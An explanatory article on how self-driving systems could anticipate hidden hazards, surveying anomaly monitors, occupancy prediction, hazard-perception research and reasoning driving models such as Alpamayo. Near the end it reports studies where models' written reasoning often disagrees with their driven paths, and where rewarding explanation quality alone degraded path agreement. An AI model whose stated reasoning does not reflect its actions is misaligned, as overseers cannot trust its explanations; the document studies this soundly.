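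Language models are also slow. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, therefore split the work into a fast check and a slow one. For the fast check, a small model turns the current observation into a list of numbers e, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings eᵢ of earlier, uneventful observations:

s(e) = −maxᵢ (eᵢ · e)/(‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

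The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction, so s is low if the robot has met something similar before. If s passes a threshold, a large language model classifies the anomaly as harmless or as needing one of several prepared responses. The robot keeps those responses available while it waits for the result.

The fast check ran 20 times a second on a computer small enough to fit in a robot. It was 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet, which implies about 18 seconds per GPT-4 answer. Sinha and colleagues found that it also detected anomalies better than large models reasoning step by step. However, the slow model runs only if the fast one raises an alarm. A ball is a small part of a residential street, so the embedding of a street with a ball may lie very close to that of the same street without it.

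Newer monitors use vision-language models, which process both images and text. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses one to check a scene against a set of expectations, such as that the road contains no unexpected objects and that the traffic lights make sense for the junction. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025), Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues had a model describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before judging the whole scene. They then used the results, with human corrections, to train a smaller model that answers in one step. On 1,020 real driving pictures, half of them anomalous, the smaller model caught 90.8% of the anomalies and classified 93.8% of all the pictures correctly.

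Those figures imply false alarms on about 3% of normal pictures. Anomalies are far rarer in real driving than in the test. If one scene in 10,000 is anomalous, the same model would raise about 350 false alarms for every real one. The test also uses still pictures, so the model could not distinguish a rolling ball from a stationary one.

Many anomalies need no response, which is another reason not to raise an alarm for every strange scene. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead checks whether the car's behaviour fits the scene. The monitor processes part of a video, predicts whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait, and then compares this prediction with what the car did. It was correct on 83.0% of 235 artificial clips, compared with 74.5% for the same model when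 it received the whole video and answered in one step.

The monitor was much better at detecting overreactions than missed hazards. In a version with hand-picked cut-off times, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, such as a stop sign in an advertisement, but only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to a real danger. It took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor, and a car at 30 mph travels about 630 metres in that time, so for now the monitor can only help engineers review recordings.

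It would also miss the error in the ball example. Its comparison rule treats "continue" and "slow down" as compatible, so even if it correctly predicted that the car should slow down, it would accept the car passing the ball at full speed.

### Checking only whether space is filled

Occupancy prediction can detect an object without having to name it. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates the probability that something fills each one. A common research grid covers 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres, using 640,000 cubes that are each 40 centimetres wide.

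To produce training labels, researchers combine lidar measurements from many moments of a drive. A cube of space counts as filled if a laser pulse bounced back from inside it, empty if pulses only passed through it, and unknown if none reached it. A network can then learn to make the same estimates from camera pictures. Tesla presented a system of this kind in 2022. Some versions also estimate how the contents of each cube are moving.

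A system like this could have helped in Tempe. It would have registered the woman and her bicycle as occupied space moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever label the classifier gave them. Extending a straight line through her recent positions would probably have been enough to predict the collision.

Occupancy prediction can still miss small objects. A football fills less than 9% of a 40-centimetre cube, so the network may mark the cube as empty. A network trained mostly on cars, people and buildings may also do badly on unusual shapes, especially if it has only cameras. Detecting an obstacle helps only if the rest of the system uses that information. TransFuser++, the only model with lidar in the tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, drove into an obstacle that its lidar data clearly showed.

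The grid also leaves out everything about an object except its position, shape and movement. A plastic bag drifting across a motorway can fill the same cubes as a rock. The car should drive through the bag, because braking hard for it could cause a rear-end collision, but it should avoid the rock if it can. Choosing correctly requires information about what the object is made of or how such objects behave.

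A good occupancy grid can help the car avoid hitting the ball, but it doesn't show any need to slow down if the ball will be out of the lane in time. The cubes behind the parked cars are still unknown, and the ball's appearance doesn't raise the grid's estimate of the chance that one of them contains a child.

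## Inferring the child from the ball

The ball is evidence about a part of the street hidden from the car's sensors. A driving system has to estimate how much the ball raises the chance that a child is there, then decide whether the resulting chance justifies slowing down. This calculation is simple once someone has thought of the child, but it is much harder to build software that considers the possibility of a child, or of a less familiar hazard, early enough to help.

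### When slowing down pays

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that a child runs out in front of the car after the ball.
- H is the expected harm if the child runs out and the car has kept its speed.
- h is the expected harm if the child runs out and the car has already slowed down.
- c is the cost of slowing down, whether or not a child comes.

Keeping the same speed has an expected cost of pH, and slowing down has an expected cost of c + ph. Slowing down is therefore better when

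p > c/(H − h)

Suppose that slowing from 30 to 20 mph costs the equivalent of $1. That covers a few seconds' delay for the people in the car and behind it, plus the tiny chance of a rear-end collision. Suppose also that if a child does come, slowing down prevents $1 million of harm on average. Then the car should slow down whenever p is above one in a million.

The ball changes p according to Bayes' rule:

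odds of a child after the ball = odds before × P(ball | child)/P(ball | no child)

Suppose a child runs out of a given gap between parked cars once in 10 million passes, and a ball comes out first in a tenth of those cases. Suppose also that a ball rolls out with nobody following it once in 100,000 passes. A ball is then 0.1/0.00001 = 10,000 times as likely to appear when a child is about to run out as when no child is, so seeing one raises the chance of a child from one in 10 million to about one in 1,000. That is a thousand times the threshold, even though about 999 of every 1,000 balls are not followed by a child.

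These figures are invented, but the car should still slow down for the ball even if any one of them is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Without a ball, p is only a factor of ten below the threshold, so someone who put a higher value on the harm might want the car to drive at 20 mph along the whole street.

How much harm slowing down prevents also depends on how far ahead the child appears. The table shows how fast the car is going when it reaches the child, assuming the same hard braking on a dry road as before. The driver takes one second to react, and the computer takes a fifth of a second.

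| Child appears | Driver, from 30 mph | Driver, from 20 mph | Computer, from 30 mph | Computer, from 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres ahead | 30 mph | 20 mph | 27 mph | 13 mph |
| 10 metres ahead | 30 mph | 18 mph | 20 mph | Stops |
| 15 metres ahead | 28 mph | Stops | 6 mph | Stops |
| 20 metres ahead | 21 mph | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 25 metres ahead | 9 mph | Stops | Stops | Stops |

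The driver needs 26.3 metres to stop from 30 mph and 14.7 metres from 20 mph, while the computer needs 15.5 and 7.5 metres. If a child appears 20 metres ahead, the computer can stop in time even from 30 mph, so it gains nothing by slowing early. If the child appears 10 metres ahead, the computer can stop in time only if it has already slowed to 20 mph, and from 30 mph it would hit the child at 20 mph.

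The formula also helps decide how the car should respond, which John Adams considered the tricky part. Stopping completely for every ball would have greater drawbacks than slowing down and would add protection only at the shortest distances. Once the car has passed the gap, p drops to almost zero and the car can speed up again.

But the formula cannot suggest the child. An engineer can estimate p only after deciding what might follow the ball.

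### What experienced drivers notice

Psychologists study anticipation with the hazard prediction test, which resembles the problem of the ball. People watch a video filmed from a moving car. The screen goes black just before a hazard develops, and they say what will happen next. Ventsislavova and Crundall, in *The hazard prediction test*, showed 61 people 15 clips. For some participants the clips ended just as the hazard began, and for others about 0.6 or 1.2 seconds earlier. In the clips that ended earliest, a pedestrian might still be walking along the pavement with no obvious intention of crossing.

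Experienced drivers, defined as those who had been driving for at least a year since passing their test, predicted more hazards than novices. In an earlier experiment by Crundall, people predicted 57% of hazards correctly when the clips ended about 1.2 seconds early. Crundall also found that hazards emerging from behind something, such as a pedestrian behind a parked truck, distinguished experienced drivers from novices better than hazards that could be predicted from a visible road user's behaviour.

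Ventsislavova and Crundall describe a study in which the video paused on its last frame instead of going black, and the test no longer distinguished the two groups. With unlimited time to search the picture, novices could find the clue. They apparently knew what it meant but had not found it quickly enough while the video was running.

Noticing a hazard is also different from responding to it. Less experienced drivers tend to look at the road directly in front of them, while experienced drivers scan far ahead and to the sides, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning How to Look Leads to Safer Drivers*. Yet *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* cites many video studies in which young novices spotted hazards as early as experienced drivers did but took longer to respond. How dangerous people judged a hazard to be strongly affected their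 response time.

A person may be able to explain, when asked, why a ball on the road suggests a child is nearby, yet fail to notice one while driving, or notice it and slow down too late. A machine can also fail at explaining, noticing or slowing down in time, and a test of one ability provides little evidence about the others.

Many crashes happen because drivers fail to anticipate hazards. *HazAPP*, the plan for a trial that helps parents teach teenagers to drive, attributes over 45% of novice drivers' crashes to a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard. It also reports that teenagers' crashes fall by 40% after 18 months of driving. In Queensland, learners who fail a hazard perception test face a further year of restrictions, such as no driving in the dark. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training* reports that the crash risk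 of those who fail is still 25% higher that year than that of learners who pass. This comparison does not prove that poor anticipation causes the extra crashes, since people who fail may also drive worse in other ways. Ventsislavova and Crundall also list several hazard perception tests that failed to distinguish safer drivers from riskier ones.

Training seems to improve hazard perception. *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 57 papers on road users of all kinds. Training improved drivers' scores by 0.78 standard deviations, which would put the average trained driver ahead of about 78% of untrained ones. A single session may be enough, but it is unclear how long the improvement lasts and whether it carries over to real roads. *Hazard Perception in Driving*, a review of the field, provides some evidence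 from real roads. It cites an estimate that adding a hazard perception test to the British licence cut new drivers' crashes on public roads, excluding low-speed ones, by 11.3% in the following year. According to the review, however, the skill seems to take decades of driving to acquire.

People are an imperfect standard for machines. Drivers sometimes look straight at an approaching motorcycle and pull out in front of it, an error that *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes as "looked but failed to see". The paper also explains that people see sharply only in a small area around the point where they are looking. A car can process the pictures from all its cameras at once, which gives it an advantage in finding the clue if it has learned what to look for.

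### Writing the knowledge down

Engineers can write the missing knowledge into a car's software by hand. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* traces this approach back to systems that stored links between visible conditions and hidden hazards, such as a stopped bus and a child stepping out from behind it. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* argues that default rules with exceptions can capture much of common sense. One such rule might be that when a ball rolls into the road, there is a person near where it came from, unless a strong wind is blowing.

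With such rules, a program can infer the presence of objects that no sensor has detected. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, wrote rules about how vehicles behave near an obstacle. If the cars ahead behave that way, the program infers that something is blocking the road, even though the vision model has not found it. Kimbrell tested the rules in the CARLA simulator with 100 and 200 vehicles. Adding them to the vision model improved the results by an amount that depended on how often the rules applied.

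A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation. *Knowledge-based Entity Prediction for Improved Machine Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Wickramarachchi, Henson and Sheth, 2022) uses the ball as its main example. The graph could contain the facts that a ball is a toy, that children play with toys and that children often live in residential neighbourhoods. A program that follows these links can predict that the scene includes a child whom the cameras have not detected.

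The program gives every item and relation in the graph a list of numbers, which it uses to score how plausible a missing link is. On scenes from PandaSet, a public collection of driving recordings, the best of three scoring methods predicted missing kinds of object with 88.9% accuracy. The other two managed 23% and 18%. The best result is weaker evidence than it seems that the program could infer a child from a ball. A program can probably do well on ordinary traffic scenes by learning which things often appear together, but it would not learn to connect balls with children from recordings with hardly any balls. That connection has to come from outside the driving data. Even then, the prediction "this scene includes a child" does not give the planner the child's position behind the second parked car or the possibility that the child may appear within two seconds.

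### Keeping hidden road users in mind

Concluding from a rolling ball that somebody kicked it is an example of abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to the explanation that best accounts for it. Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019), in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, use abduction to keep track of road users who disappear from view, such as a cyclist behind a turning car. Their program repeats these steps for every video frame:

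1. A neural network detects the visible objects and draws a box around each.
2. For every object it is already tracking, the program predicts from earlier movement where the box should be now.
3. A logic solver pairs the predicted boxes with the detected ones, preferring pairs that overlap the most.
4. If a tracked object has no matching detection, the solver has to explain why. The object may have left the picture, the detector may have missed it, or it may be behind something else. The solver can choose the last explanation only if the object's predicted box overlaps that of another object.
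5. The program remembers the hidden object, estimates where and when it will reappear, and issues a warning if that is in front of the car.

In one recording, a car vanished behind another car that was turning left. The program explained the disappearance at frame 179 and predicted that the hidden car would reappear at frame 202.

Suchan and colleagues tested the method on KITTI, a standard set of street recordings. A combined score for tracking cars, which penalizes missed objects, false detections and mix-ups, rose from 45.7% to 50.5%. Cases where the program confused one car with another fell from 1,097 to 165, although false detections rose from 785 to 1,311. The longer version, *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020), adds a test on crowded scenes filmed from slightly above. The improvement there was only 1.2 percentage points, probably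 because few people in those videos disappeared completely behind others.

The method processed about 34 frames a second on the KITTI recordings, but it slows down sharply as the number of objects grows. In an artificial test, each frame took 0.06 seconds with 20 objects, 0.5 seconds with 50 and 4 seconds with 100.

The program correctly treats a cyclist who disappears from the camera's view as still on the road. Babies understand that hidden objects still exist at around two to five months, as Melanie Mitchell notes in an essay reprinted by The Next Web. The program also outputs its reason in a form engineers can read and correct.

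However, the "hides behind" rule works only for something the program has already tracked. A child who has been behind the parked cars all along has no track, so there is no disappearance to explain. The program also pairs a detection with a track only if both have the same type, so the changing labels in the Tempe crash could have broken the woman's track.

A programmer could add a rule that if a ball is rolling, somebody set it in motion. The same rule would cover shopping trolleys and prams, so one hand-written rule can cover several hazards. But it would need exceptions for hills, wind and objects that have fallen off lorries, and the car would have to recognise each of these from its sensor data. Suchan and colleagues list six kinds of dangerous situation by hand, including a blocked lane and a person getting out of a parked vehicle. A loose horse fits one of the six only when it blocks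 a lane or is hidden behind something.

### The argument about common sense

Mitchell suspects that a machine would have to learn more as babies do, by acting in the world and testing its expectations, instead of relying on written-down facts. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, Gary Marcus argues that a person who comes across a parade needs no data about parades to decide to stop and wait, whereas a learned system has "just" memorised its examples and may fail when something new appears. Marcus concludes that driverless cars depend too much on data and too little on reasoning.

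The claim about memorising is too strong, because models in the Fail2Drive tests often braked for deer. But they also drove into walls, which is the kind of error Marcus has in mind. It is harder to tell from this evidence whether a machine needs to learn like a baby, although a model can learn at least the connection between the ball and the child from text.

### Training models on the seconds before a hazard

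*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* tests whether vision-language models can use such connections. Its dataset, PotentialRiskQA, has 523 clips filmed from moving vehicles. Experts marked when a precursor appeared in each clip, when the hazard itself became visible, and when a collision or near-collision happened. The models receive only frames recorded before the hazard is visible. The median gap between precursor and hazard is 1.63 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 22 metres.

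The largest group, with 153 clips, involves road users in blind spots. Other clips show cargo that may fall, unusual objects or a driver ahead who brakes for no visible reason. For each clip, the model must describe the scene, identify the precursor, name the hidden risk and recommend an action.

The researchers trained seven small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on general driving data and then on their own clips. A larger model, Qwen-VL-max, scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 against reference answers. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

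| Model | Hidden risk, before training | Hidden risk, after | Action, before | Action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.256 ± 0.073 | 0.274 ± 0.090 | 0.327 | 0.789 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.265 ± 0.081 | 0.449 ± 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.813 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.291 ± 0.085 | 0.368 ± 0.094 | 0.504 | 0.832 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.321 ± 0.090 | 0.419 ± 0.098 | 0.359 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 ± 0.082 | 0.338 ± 0.097 | 0.475 | 0.792 |
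| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.222 ± 0.085 | 0.389 ± 0.098 | 0.414 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.359 ± 0.094 | 0.389 ± 0.098 | 0.595 | 0.807 |

The average score for the recommended action rose from 0.42 to 0.80, while the average for identifying the hidden risk rose only from 0.28 to 0.38. The before and after intervals for hidden risk overlap for every model except InternVL3.5-2B, which has a very small gap between them. The training probably helped a little, since all seven models improved, but their results are not independent because they all answered questions about the same 78 or so test clips.

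The models could recommend the right action without identifying the danger. Every clip leads to a hazard, so a model that learned to answer "slow down and keep lane" almost every time would score well. Results for all 523 clips, including those used in training, fit this explanation. At crossings and junctions with blind spots, Qwen3-VL-8B's score for identifying the risk fell from 0.41 to 0.29 after training, while its action score rose from 0.56 to 0.75. On the four clips with damaged road surfaces, the trained model scored zero for the risk and 0.77 for the action.

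Slowing down for a vague reason can still be the right choice under the decision formula. But the test has no clips in which nothing happens, so it cannot measure how often the trained models would slow down needlessly. Mitchell predicted a similar outcome for tests of common sense, where researchers would train a program to pass without giving it the general ability.

The scores also depend on the judge. Qwen-VL helped write the reference answers, Qwen-VL-max graded the responses, and three of the seven models belong to the same family. Experts checked 10% of the reference answers and sent back 3.8% of those, but this check does not rule out bias in the grading toward a familiar style of answer. The trained models still made unsupported claims about risk. The best of them scored 0.26 for avoiding such claims, where 1 is perfect. Among the weak answers the researchers inspected, 80.6% mixed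 up which road user was where or what it was doing.

### Noticing a hazard without a hint

In one motorway clip, the brake lights of the SUV ahead came on, a possible sign of an obstacle out of view. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B reported "No unusual" and recommended keeping the same speed. After training, it inferred a hidden obstacle and recommended slowing down. Its instructions were to look for a precursor, though, so it did not make this inference entirely on its own.

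*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, without extra training, on 500 still pictures of roads in Bangladesh. The models were right about whether a hazard was present in 88.0% to 89.2% of the pictures. Always answering "yes" would have done about as well, because 89.0% of the pictures contain a hazard.

The models did far worse at judging whether the danger was immediate or latent, meaning it might develop later. They were right in only 1.6% to 12.4% of cases, although always answering "latent" would have scored 80.8%. MiniCPM-V-4.6 never chose "latent". InternVL3-8B was the most accurate on severity, at 61.2%, but recognised none of the 58 most serious hazards.

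Between 67% and 73% of the models' lists of recommended actions shared at least one item with the reference list, but at most 1.6% matched it completely. The models often chose generally safe actions, such as slowing down, and struggled with more specific ones, such as watching the area hidden behind a bus.

A still picture does not show speed, and one student labelled each picture before others reviewed it, so some disagreements about timing may be due to the labels. Al Maruf and colleagues also warn against assuming that larger or proprietary models would fail as often. *Robusto-2* (2026) provides a little evidence about a larger model, Google's Gemini, from dashcam videos of Lima and New York. In one New York clip, Gemini's ratings were similar to those of people from both cities, but it based its answer about right of way on a red light that did not exist. The question was about a visible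 junction, so we can infer little from it about how Gemini would handle a hidden hazard.

A better test of unprompted noticing would run a model continuously over ordinary driving and record when it raises an alarm. *Vision and Language* (2026) partly does this. It uses a vision-language model to produce a hazard signal that varies over time, with a general alarm that needs no list of hazard types. The test uses about 200 videos of unexpected hazards, such as pedestrians falling into the road and deer, mixed with enough ordinary driving that about half the frames contain no hazard. People marked when each future hazard first became visible and when it became dangerous, for instance when a dog on the pavement ran into the road.

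Unlike PotentialRiskQA, this design can penalise a model that sounds the alarm all the time. But the researchers set the alarm threshold using the hazard videos themselves, which makes good results easier to get. Hazards also appear in half of all frames, far more often than in real driving.

### Slowing down in time

Inferring the child from the ball helps only if the system finishes before the child appears. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, the full reasoning chain took 1.49 seconds with InternVL3.5-4B and 2.35 seconds with Qwen3-VL-8B on a data-centre processor. A car at 30 mph travels 20 metres in 1.49 seconds and 31.5 metres in 2.35 seconds. The median precursor gives 22 metres of warning, so the smaller model would finish just before the hazard appeared and the larger one well after.

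Leaving out the explanation removes only part of the delay, since the models still took 1.15 and 2.02 seconds to give just an action. Using one second of video instead of two cut the smaller model's time for the full answer to 0.99 seconds. With the shorter video, the model identified the hidden risk slightly better but made more unsupported claims.

A system that reacted to the precursor in a fifth of a second could spend most of the 1.63 seconds braking. Slowing by 3 metres per second every second, which is firm but well short of emergency braking, would bring the car down to about 20 mph by the time the hazard appeared. From that speed, the computer in the earlier table can stop for a child 10 metres ahead.

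A planner could save time by using the model's internal signals directly instead of waiting for it to write an answer. The researchers connected Qwen3-VL-8B to a small planner and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. Training on the hazard clips together with the general driving data raised the planning score from 67.1 to 71.1 out of 100. The planned paths made more progress and avoided more collisions, so the planner had not simply become more cautious. But the test was open-loop and did not measure whether the car would slow down for a ball before the child appeared.

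## Driving models that reason in language

Text and pictures on the internet cover many events that no fleet has recorded. Developers therefore build driving models on top of vision-language models trained on this material, and hope that the knowledge will carry over to steering and braking. A reasoning driving model usually writes a short explanation before it outputs a path. If a ball rolls into the road, the explanation helps only if the model connects the ball with a child and changes the path as a result. In experiments from 2026, what the models wrote often had little effect on how they drove.

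### From camera images to a path

The chip maker NVIDIA gives a detailed account of one such model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model works in these steps:

1. Two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, supply images from the last two seconds. An encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason takes in these tokens, the car's recent motion and sometimes the route. NVIDIA had trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers meant to teach it how the physical world works.
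3. Cosmos-Reason writes a short explanation that links a decision to its cause, for instance that the car will move left because a stopped truck blocks the right side of the lane.
4. A smaller network, the path decoder, receives Cosmos-Reason's internal signals for both the images and the explanation. It outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second, which set the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns.
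5. Simple equations of motion convert these controls into positions on the road.

The path decoder uses a method called flow matching. During training, the computer takes the driver's real controls a, draws random noise ε and mixes the two as t·a + (1 − t)·ε, with t between 0 and 1. From this mixture, a network v learns to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the real controls. When the model drives, the decoder starts from pure noise and repeats

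a(t + δ) = a(t) + δ·v(a(t), observation, explanation)

until t reaches 1, which takes ten rounds if δ is 0.1. Different starting noise can produce different paths, so the model can propose several for the same scene.

The decoder receives the image signals as well as the explanation, so it could in principle plan a good path without using the explanation.

### Teaching the model to explain

NVIDIA has 80,000 hours of driving recordings from 25 countries, which show what drivers did but not why. The company therefore added explanations to 700,000 short clips. Large models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations, and people labelled a smaller share.

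For each clip, the labeller chooses at most one of seven speed decisions and one of eight steering decisions, then names the causes. Every cause must be visible in the two seconds before the decision, so an explanation can't cite something the driver had not yet seen. If a driver slowed for a ball and a child appeared three seconds later, the label could mention the ball but not the child.

None of the 15 decisions clearly covers slowing down for somebody who may be hidden. "Yield" applies to specific road users, and "speed adaptation" applies to features of the road such as curves and bumps. NVIDIA also criticises earlier datasets for vaguely advising caution without specifying what the car should do. That criticism is fair, but a labeller could write specifically that the car slows to 20 mph because a child may follow the ball.

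Training then has three stages:

1. The model learns to reproduce the driver's controls, both as tokens and through the path decoder.
2. It learns to imitate the explanations and paths in the labelled clips.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers for the same scene, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The third stage uses three rewards. A larger model grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference. A simple program gives 1 point if the path does what the explanation says and 0 if it does not. The last reward, for safety, penalises collisions, jerky movement and distance from the human driver's path. NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small version with 0.5 billion parameters:

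| Rewards used | Path error | Explanation grade | Agreement between explanation and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Explanation | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Explanation and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the explanations raised their grade by 45%, but the path became slightly less accurate and matched the explanation less often. A developer who judged the model by its explanations would have missed this. Adding a reward for agreement between the path and the explanation brought the path error below its original level. The first reward trains the model to explain the right decision, and the second trains it to choose a path that matches that explanation.

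### The gains over a path-only model

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with a model trained on the same clips without explanations. Each model planned six paths per scene, and its score was the average distance between the closest one and the path the human drove. On difficult scenes the distance fell from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, an improvement of just over 12%. On the ordinary test clips the improvement was 4.8%.

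A third version learned to state simple manoeuvres such as "gentle decelerate" without giving a cause. Its error on the difficult scenes was 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain required no causal explanation. All three versions had 0.5 billion parameters. Scoring each version on the best of its six paths is also generous, because a car has to select one path before the best can be identified.

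NVIDIA also tested the models in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. In 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of runs and the path-only model in 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene in 75 that is well within the margins of error, although NVIDIA describes it as a 25% reduction. The average distance between such events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the two models had almost the same average, at 0.86 and 0.87 km.

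The reduction in off-road driving is therefore the best-supported gain in the simulator. It is only indirect evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar hazards, because a model can stay on the road more reliably without having learned anything new about balls or children. The other road users in AlpaSim also repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the car does.

A much smaller model has since outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters, roughly 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1.5. The policy trained in under a day on eight graphics processors. Written reasoning is evidently not necessary for a good AlpaSim score, although it might still help in situations that AlpaSim's scenes do not include.

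### The time an explanation takes

On a powerful workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 1.3 metres in that time. Generating a 40-token explanation took 70 of those milliseconds. Generating the path token by token, instead of with flow matching, would have raised the total to 312 milliseconds.

The 99-millisecond time depends on the explanation being short. Generating a 400-token explanation at the same rate would take 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels more than nine metres. Larger models are also slower. In the public version, which has about 10 billion parameters, text generation takes 78.5% of the running time, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

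Researchers have found several ways to make these models faster. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, removed 39.4% of Alpamayo 1.5's parameters and made it 1.37 times faster, with competitive driving scores in simulation. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) speeds up the reasoning and finds that path generation is then the main bottleneck. The problem remained in November 2026, when NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) discussed how to fit such models into cars' onboard computers.

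### Later models and other developers

NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 1 with open weights in January so that outside researchers could run and modify it. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same design but adds reinforcement learning, which the public version of R1 lacks. In June, NVIDIA (2026) launched Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis. It combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2-billion-parameter path decoder.

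In 2024, Waymo published EMMA, a comparable research model that builds on Google's Gemini and writes the car's future positions as text. Another reasoning model, Poutine, won Waymo's 2025 challenge on long-tail driving clips, as *Alpamayo-R1* notes. The win is evidence that such models can plan good paths in unusual scenes, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was responsible, because the challenge scored only the paths.

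The British company Wayve helped develop SimLingo, the model whose written descriptions sometimes mentioned vehicles that were not there. Wayve also created LingoQA, which tests how well models answer questions about driving scenes but does not test their driving. On it, a 7-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason scored 66.2%, compared with 62.2% for a general model of the same size and 59.6% for the older GPT-4V.

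### Ten reasoning models on 1,000 unusual scenes

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' actions match their written reasoning. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from the area around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The scenes include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h. The team used 400 of the scenes for testing.

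These scenes are unusual compared with older research datasets, but many are not new in the stronger sense. A large company's recordings would contain many examples of most of them. Night driving, for example, counts as unusual because about 88% of scenes in the popular nuScenes dataset take place by day. The team also included some ordinary junctions to test whether models follow instructions.

Each model receives an instruction, such as "turn right", and plans the next five seconds. The researchers compare its path with reference paths for the scene and start from the score of the most similar one:

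- 10 points for the path an expert drove
- 7 for the same manoeuvre about 20% too fast or too slow
- 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the instruction
- 1 for leaving the road without a crash
- 0 for a crash

An imperfect match lowers the score, and jerky or winding movement lowers it by up to two points. A path that does not resemble any reference closely enough gets 3.5 before those deductions.

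To check whether the explanation and the path agree, the researchers split the five seconds into the first three and the last two. For each part, they work out the steering and the change of speed from the path. A small language model then matches the explanation with standard descriptions of these actions. Full agreement means all four actions match.

The researchers also used a simple mathematical model of a car to turn the actions in each explanation into a separate path, labeled "stated plan" in the table. The last column shows how often the stated plan scored higher than the driving model's own path when the two disagreed, not counting ties.

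| Model | Full agreement | Score of the model's path | Score of the stated plan | Stated plan better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |
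| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |

The first four models are built for driving, the next three for robots and the last three for general use. The general models are not the strongest available in late 2026. The driving models received images from all around the car, while the robot and general models received only the current front image.

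Three older models that do not reason in language scored 3.29 (UniAD), 3.52 (DMAD) and 2.74 (Epona). Eight of the ten reasoning models beat all three. AutoVLA scored below UniAD and DMAD, and Molmo2-ER scored below all three. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Alpamayo, for example, was trained on far more driving data than UniAD.

Even the best model did only moderately well. Alpamayo 2's median score was 3.5, the same as UniAD's. A path that matches none of the references also scores 3.5.

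### Reading the agreement scores

The agreement rates would look better if the researchers had counted each action separately. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions and all four actions in 14% of scenes. That is close to the 0.56⁴, or about 10%, expected if the four matches were independent. Alpamayo's training labels also describe only the first decision after a given moment, so its explanations may leave out what the car does in the last two seconds.

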